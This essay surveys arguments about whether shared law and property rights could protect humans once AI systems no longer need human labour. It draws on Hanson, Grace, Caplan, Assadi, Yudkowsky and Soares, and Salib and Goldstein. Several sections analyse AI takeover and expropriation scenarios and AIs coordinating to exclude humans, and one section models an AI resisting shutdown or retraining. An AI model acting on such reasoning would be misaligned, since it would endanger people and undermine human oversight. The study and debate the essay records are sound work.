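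*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because a serious breakdown would make human skills valuable again, if people still had them.

Institutions must have reasons besides usefulness for looking after people, since most rich countries spend heavily on pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and they have working children who pay taxes, vote and expect to retire themselves. An aging mother stops working in an economy that still depends on human labor. If AI replaced that labor everywhere, no retired parent would have working children to speak up for them.

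## Protection by law instead of affection: Hanson's human retirees

Robin Hanson, the economist who compared AI systems to descendants who settle in space, thinks humanity should aim to be protected by law instead of affection. A retired woman, for example, can live safely in a town where nobody loves her. If the police investigate burglaries and the bank pays out her savings, she can hire strangers to do much of what a devoted daughter would do.

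### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson made the argument in a 2009 blog post. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, and most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law was more important than the robots' values.

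Hanson compared the question to emigration. A woman who had to leave her country would want a new one where people paid well for her skills, sold her good things cheaply and didn't rob her. She wouldn't look for a country full of sickly people or choose by studying surveys of national values. If she were retiring, her skills would matter less, but she would still need people not to rob her. Hanson argued that humanity will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than people. If the robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world they barely understand.

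Hanson's argument depends on humans and robots sharing the same law, because robots with a separate law for humans could drop it without endangering their own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he therefore advised making the division between "them" and "us" less conspicuous and using the same institutions for both. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he put most of his hope in retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for later and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. Robots would hesitate to break these contracts for fear of unraveling contract law in general. He granted that this might not work in every scenario.

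### Minds that also retire

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a detailed version of this arrangement in a society of brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, engineers would scan a person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. The em would remember that person's life and could do the same work, typically about a thousand times faster. Ems would be so easy to copy that wages would fall close to the cost of running one. Humans couldn't live on such wages, but they would have investments, because the em economy would have grown out of things they owned.

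Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall while the total rises quickly. If the economy doubles every month and human wealth doubles every month and a half, then after a year the economy will have grown 4,096-fold and human wealth 256-fold. Humans who began with all the wealth would then own about 6 percent of it, but they would be 256 times richer. They could buy plenty of anything that factories make. But if the price of land rises with the economy, their wealth would buy only a sixteenth as much land as before.

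Ems would have reasons to respect human property. Caplan's review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson calling it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the ems' world. People today don't kill retirees and take their things, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial order everyone relies on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. People also expect to retire themselves. Ems don't expect to become human, but Hanson thinks they will retire too.

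Hanson expects ems to retire because brains become less flexible as they adapt to their surroundings. After a career that feels like a century or two, an em could no longer compete with younger ones. It could then retire cheaply by slowing down, since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousand times human speed, a century-long career takes about five weeks, so retired ems would appear within months. Like humans, they would depend on savings and public order. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expects them to be humans' allies in keeping em society stable.

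They might not be very powerful allies. Most ems in Hanson's scenario are temporary copies that end after a short task, and he expects em democracies to give faster ems more votes. If votes were proportional to speed, one typical working em would have as many votes as a thousand retirees running at human speed.

The case for relying on legal protection is also stronger with ems than with trained AI systems. An em starts with a real person's affections and fears, and it grows old in a way. A language model with fixed weights doesn't become less flexible with age, so it has a stake in retirees' rights only if it expects to be replaced and cares what happens to it afterward.

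### Grace's reasons for stable law

Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AI systems much stronger than people. It seemed to her that an AI would do better to rob and kill someone once their property was worth more than the effort of taking it plus anything the person might still produce. She changed her mind somewhat when she noticed that she had been picturing one AI and one human, whereas law operates among many agents.

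Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in a smaller conflict. This commitment can protect even someone with no power, as long as those who hold most of the group's power keep supporting it.

She gives two reasons it might do so among agents of any kind. First, defection is hard to coordinate, because plotters have to win over a majority without alerting anyone who will report them. Those they approach risk punishment just for keeping quiet, and a bigger plot is easier to discover. Second, looting one minority sets a precedent. Once a majority has done it successfully, everyone expects it to happen again, and many of the looters could be in the next minority.

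A simple calculation shows how strong the second reason could be. Let h be the share of all wealth that humans own, and suppose the other agents seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Let q be the extra chance that a looter later loses everything because of the precedent. Each looter's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h), and it keeps that wealth with probability 1 − q, so looting pays on average only if

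(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, which means h > q

If humans own 6 percent of everything, an AI that sees more than a 6 percent risk to itself in robbing them should leave them alone. If they own a tenth of one percent, a very small risk is enough to deter it. So humans would become less worth robbing as their share of wealth fell.

Grace's other two reasons, compassion and conformity, may depend on human nature. Most people are compassionate enough not to rob a powerless minority even if they could do so safely. Conformity helps preserve whatever arrangement exists, but it could speed up a collapse once enough people had changed sides. Grace doesn't know whether advanced robots would be more or less conformist than humans.

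Hanson's comparison to retirees is poor evidence for the power of law, because compassion or a wish to look good would also keep society from conspiring to rob the elderly. The behavior of people who lack empathy doesn't settle the question either, since they live among others who have it. Grace suggests looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities, foreigners at certain times and the dead. Some of them have fared terribly. She thinks they usually do much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively. The dead are a weaker example than they seem, because a will usually has a living heir who wants the court to enforce it.

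Grace warns that looting is more likely when the victims are clearly different from everyone else. Potential looters can then expect others on their side to join in, and the robbery looks like a special case rather than a precedent. In the formula, q falls toward zero, and looting is profitable however little humans own. She therefore thinks humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendships between humans and robots and no separate laws. Power would also have to be spread widely. Three agents as strong as all the others combined could organize a takeover far more easily than millions could, and a million copies of one model might act as a single agent.

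### What protects retirees today

Besides the law, pensioners have their votes, their wealth and their working children to protect them.

Humans could keep the legal right to vote for a long time, but votes matter only if the people or machines that carry out decisions obey the result. If voters can't operate, inspect or switch off the machines, their right to vote is itself a legal claim that needs protection. If AI systems also gained the vote, humans could soon be a tiny minority of voters.

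The human retirees' wealth would last longer, at least in absolute terms. Caplan thinks that humans in Hanson's scenario would be rich and ultimately in charge, much as shareholders control a company without doing its work. But shareholders have that control because courts recognize their shares. Wealth can buy humans allies, including AI systems that earn their living by working for human owners, but it also makes humans a target for theft.

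Retirees today have relatives among the people who enforce the law, and this is the protection humanity would lose most completely. A retired teacher's son may be a judge or a police officer, and his colleagues have parents too. An em might still think of the mother of the person it was copied from as its own. A trained model has no human family and would have comparable ties only if people deliberately built them.

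Hanson's retiree abroad has fewer sources of protection than a pensioner at home. He often can't vote in national elections and may have no family in the country, yet his apartment is usually safe. That is some evidence that law can protect people without votes or relatives. But his home government might complain on his behalf, and humanity would have no outside government to do the same. His hosts also want other foreigners to keep coming and spending money.

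### Caplan's hundred generations

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected that Hanson's hope is weak because ems experience millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he put the chance of it happening within a human year at around 40 percent.

That figure requires about a hundred generations a year:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year feels like a thousand years, which is only 40 generations if each lasts 25 years. The risk that humans lose their property in a given year is then 18 percent. If a generation lasts as long as a century-long career, there are ten a year and the risk is 5 percent. Caplan's number is therefore too high for a typical em, but the objection still holds, because at 18 percent a year humans would have only about a 13 percent chance of keeping their property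 for a decade.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He had claimed little about what would follow the em era, which he expected to last only a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that guarantees weren't the issue, since his own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year. Caplan's own 40 percent figure doesn't quite support that conclusion, but Hanson didn't identify an error in Caplan's reasoning in his reply. Hanson had also named wars and revolutions among fast ems as probably the main long-run danger to humans.

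Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen. He thinks people would copy the most docile workers, much as they bred dogs from wolves, so ems would pose no serious threat. But then human safety would depend on the character of the machines, which Hanson wanted people to worry about less.

### Whether human property would survive

The debate has since moved from ems to AI systems like those companies now train. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would respect the property of humans who did no work, provided that the AI systems owned property too. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

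Assadi's main example is Alaska. Its non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution, seize that property and win any war that followed. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't. Assadi thinks the main reason is that everybody else would worry about being next and stop working and investing. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The civil war surely caused some of that collapse.

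Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that Alaskans are useful and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. If humans produced nothing, AI systems could distinguish those who do something useful from those who don't and remove only the second group, so the working systems would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replied that the line would threaten them later. If weak, medium and strong AI systems all have savings, continued progress will make the weak ones useless while they still own property, putting them in the same position as the humans before them. Anyone who might one day stop working has reason to oppose a rule that allows the useless to be robbed. Assadi was wary of using human retirees as evidence, because people have special norms about the old. His argument depends on obsolescence instead of aging, so it requires progress to continue.

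Filan then imagined AI systems that would never become obsolete and did 60 percent of the work. Assadi thought they might still hold back, because the others would fear for their own property and demand more for their labor. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could destroy the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option the 49 states don't have with Alaska. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the victims could leave nothing worth stealing. Filan thought that could go either way.

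Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, doubt that robbing humans would frighten other AI systems, just as nobody concludes that a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his hens. AI systems could respect each other's property strictly while leaving humans out of the agreement. They might also have better ways than law to trust one another, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when the humans would take over, but they are confident that the mice wouldn't stay in charge.

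Assadi thinks this overrates how well AI systems will coordinate, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. These are good reasons to doubt perfect cooperation. But if AI systems can all tell who is human, they may need very little cooperation to leave humans out, even if they can't inspect each other's minds.

Assadi's better reply is that the parties would already share institutions. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man who sells ice cream on the beach, yet it doesn't seize his cart. The clearest case he knows of in which total expropriation may have served the conquerors' interests is British Tasmania in the nineteenth century, where two societies with no shared law and a vast gap in technology met suddenly. He expects AI systems to enter the economy gradually, through mixed organizations, and so to be committed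 to human property law by the time they no longer need human workers. He puts the chance of self-improvement rapid enough to prevent this at only 5 to 10 percent.

A legal order can also harm humans without anyone breaking the law. A reader of Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would give free oxygen to everyone already alive, and anyone born later would have to buy it. No one would steal anything, and the AI systems would have little reason to fear for their own property. But ten billion humans could not outvote them, and those too poor to buy oxygen for a child could not have one.

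### Legal rights for AI systems

Shared law can protect humans only if AI systems are parties to it. Under present law, they own nothing and are property. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), argue that this makes violence more likely. If an AI's goals match the company's by 40 percent and the company could have one that matches by 80 percent, it has a strong reason to switch off or retrain the first. A capable AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

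Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Some made-up payoffs show the problem, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gains 1 by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if neither attacked. A promise not to attack is worthless, because a side that broke it and won would leave nobody able to sue.

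Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Humans could then offer computing power, for example, in exchange for a cancer cure. Suppose such trade brings each side v a year for as long as peace lasts, and the yearly discount factor is 0.9. The trade is then worth 10v in total, and staying peaceful beats a surprise attack if

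3 + 10v > 4

so v must be more than 0.1. Trade makes peace stable only if each side expects it, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say themselves that these rights are no panacea. But they add that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence, whereas an AI that already expects to be switched off has little to fear from punishment.

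They would not rely on a bare right to exist, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honoring it and it would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense.

Hanson's retirees are in a difficult position because v depends on what humans have to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect human labor to remain worth buying for longer than many people think, because AI systems may have better uses for their own time. But retirees, by definition, no longer sell their labor. They can still rent out land or lend money, but an attacker could kill them and take the land, whereas killing a worker destroys the labor. The repeated-trade argument therefore applies much more strongly to working humans than to retirees, who have to rely on Assadi's argument about precedent.

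Humans might also break the bargain by passing a law to confiscate what AI systems had earned, as a commenter pointed out on *Beyond Control*, a forum post about AI rights. Another commenter replied from memory that in Salib and Goldstein's model, after about 1,661 rounds, trade makes humans so rich that confiscation would hurt them. Humans might still be tempted to confiscate during the long period before that.

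Filan asked whether the proposal was really a plan to pause AI, since a company would be unlikely to pay to train a system that could quit and keep its wages. Assadi suggested that companies would train systems that were willing to hand over their earnings, or that the law could give a company a share in each system it made. Filan objected that if developers could make an AI willing to give away its wages, they could probably make it do whatever else they wanted, and humans would have little need for property law to protect them. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align but later ones to drift, so humans would gradually come to rely for protection on the law instead of the systems' values.

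Human attitudes may be an obstacle even before AIs have any influence. Caplan predicted on Econlib (2016) that most people and their legal systems wouldn't consider ems human. Hanson had earlier asked his students what should happen if he became a robot, and they said he should lose all human privileges.

Assadi thinks refusing rights to capable AI systems would create the division that humans should fear, because it would give all those systems a common grievance. He points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. But he doesn't think current models should have property, since they lack goals that persist across contexts. On his account, AI systems would have to join the property system after they acquire such goals and before they can do without human workers, and nobody knows how long that period will last.
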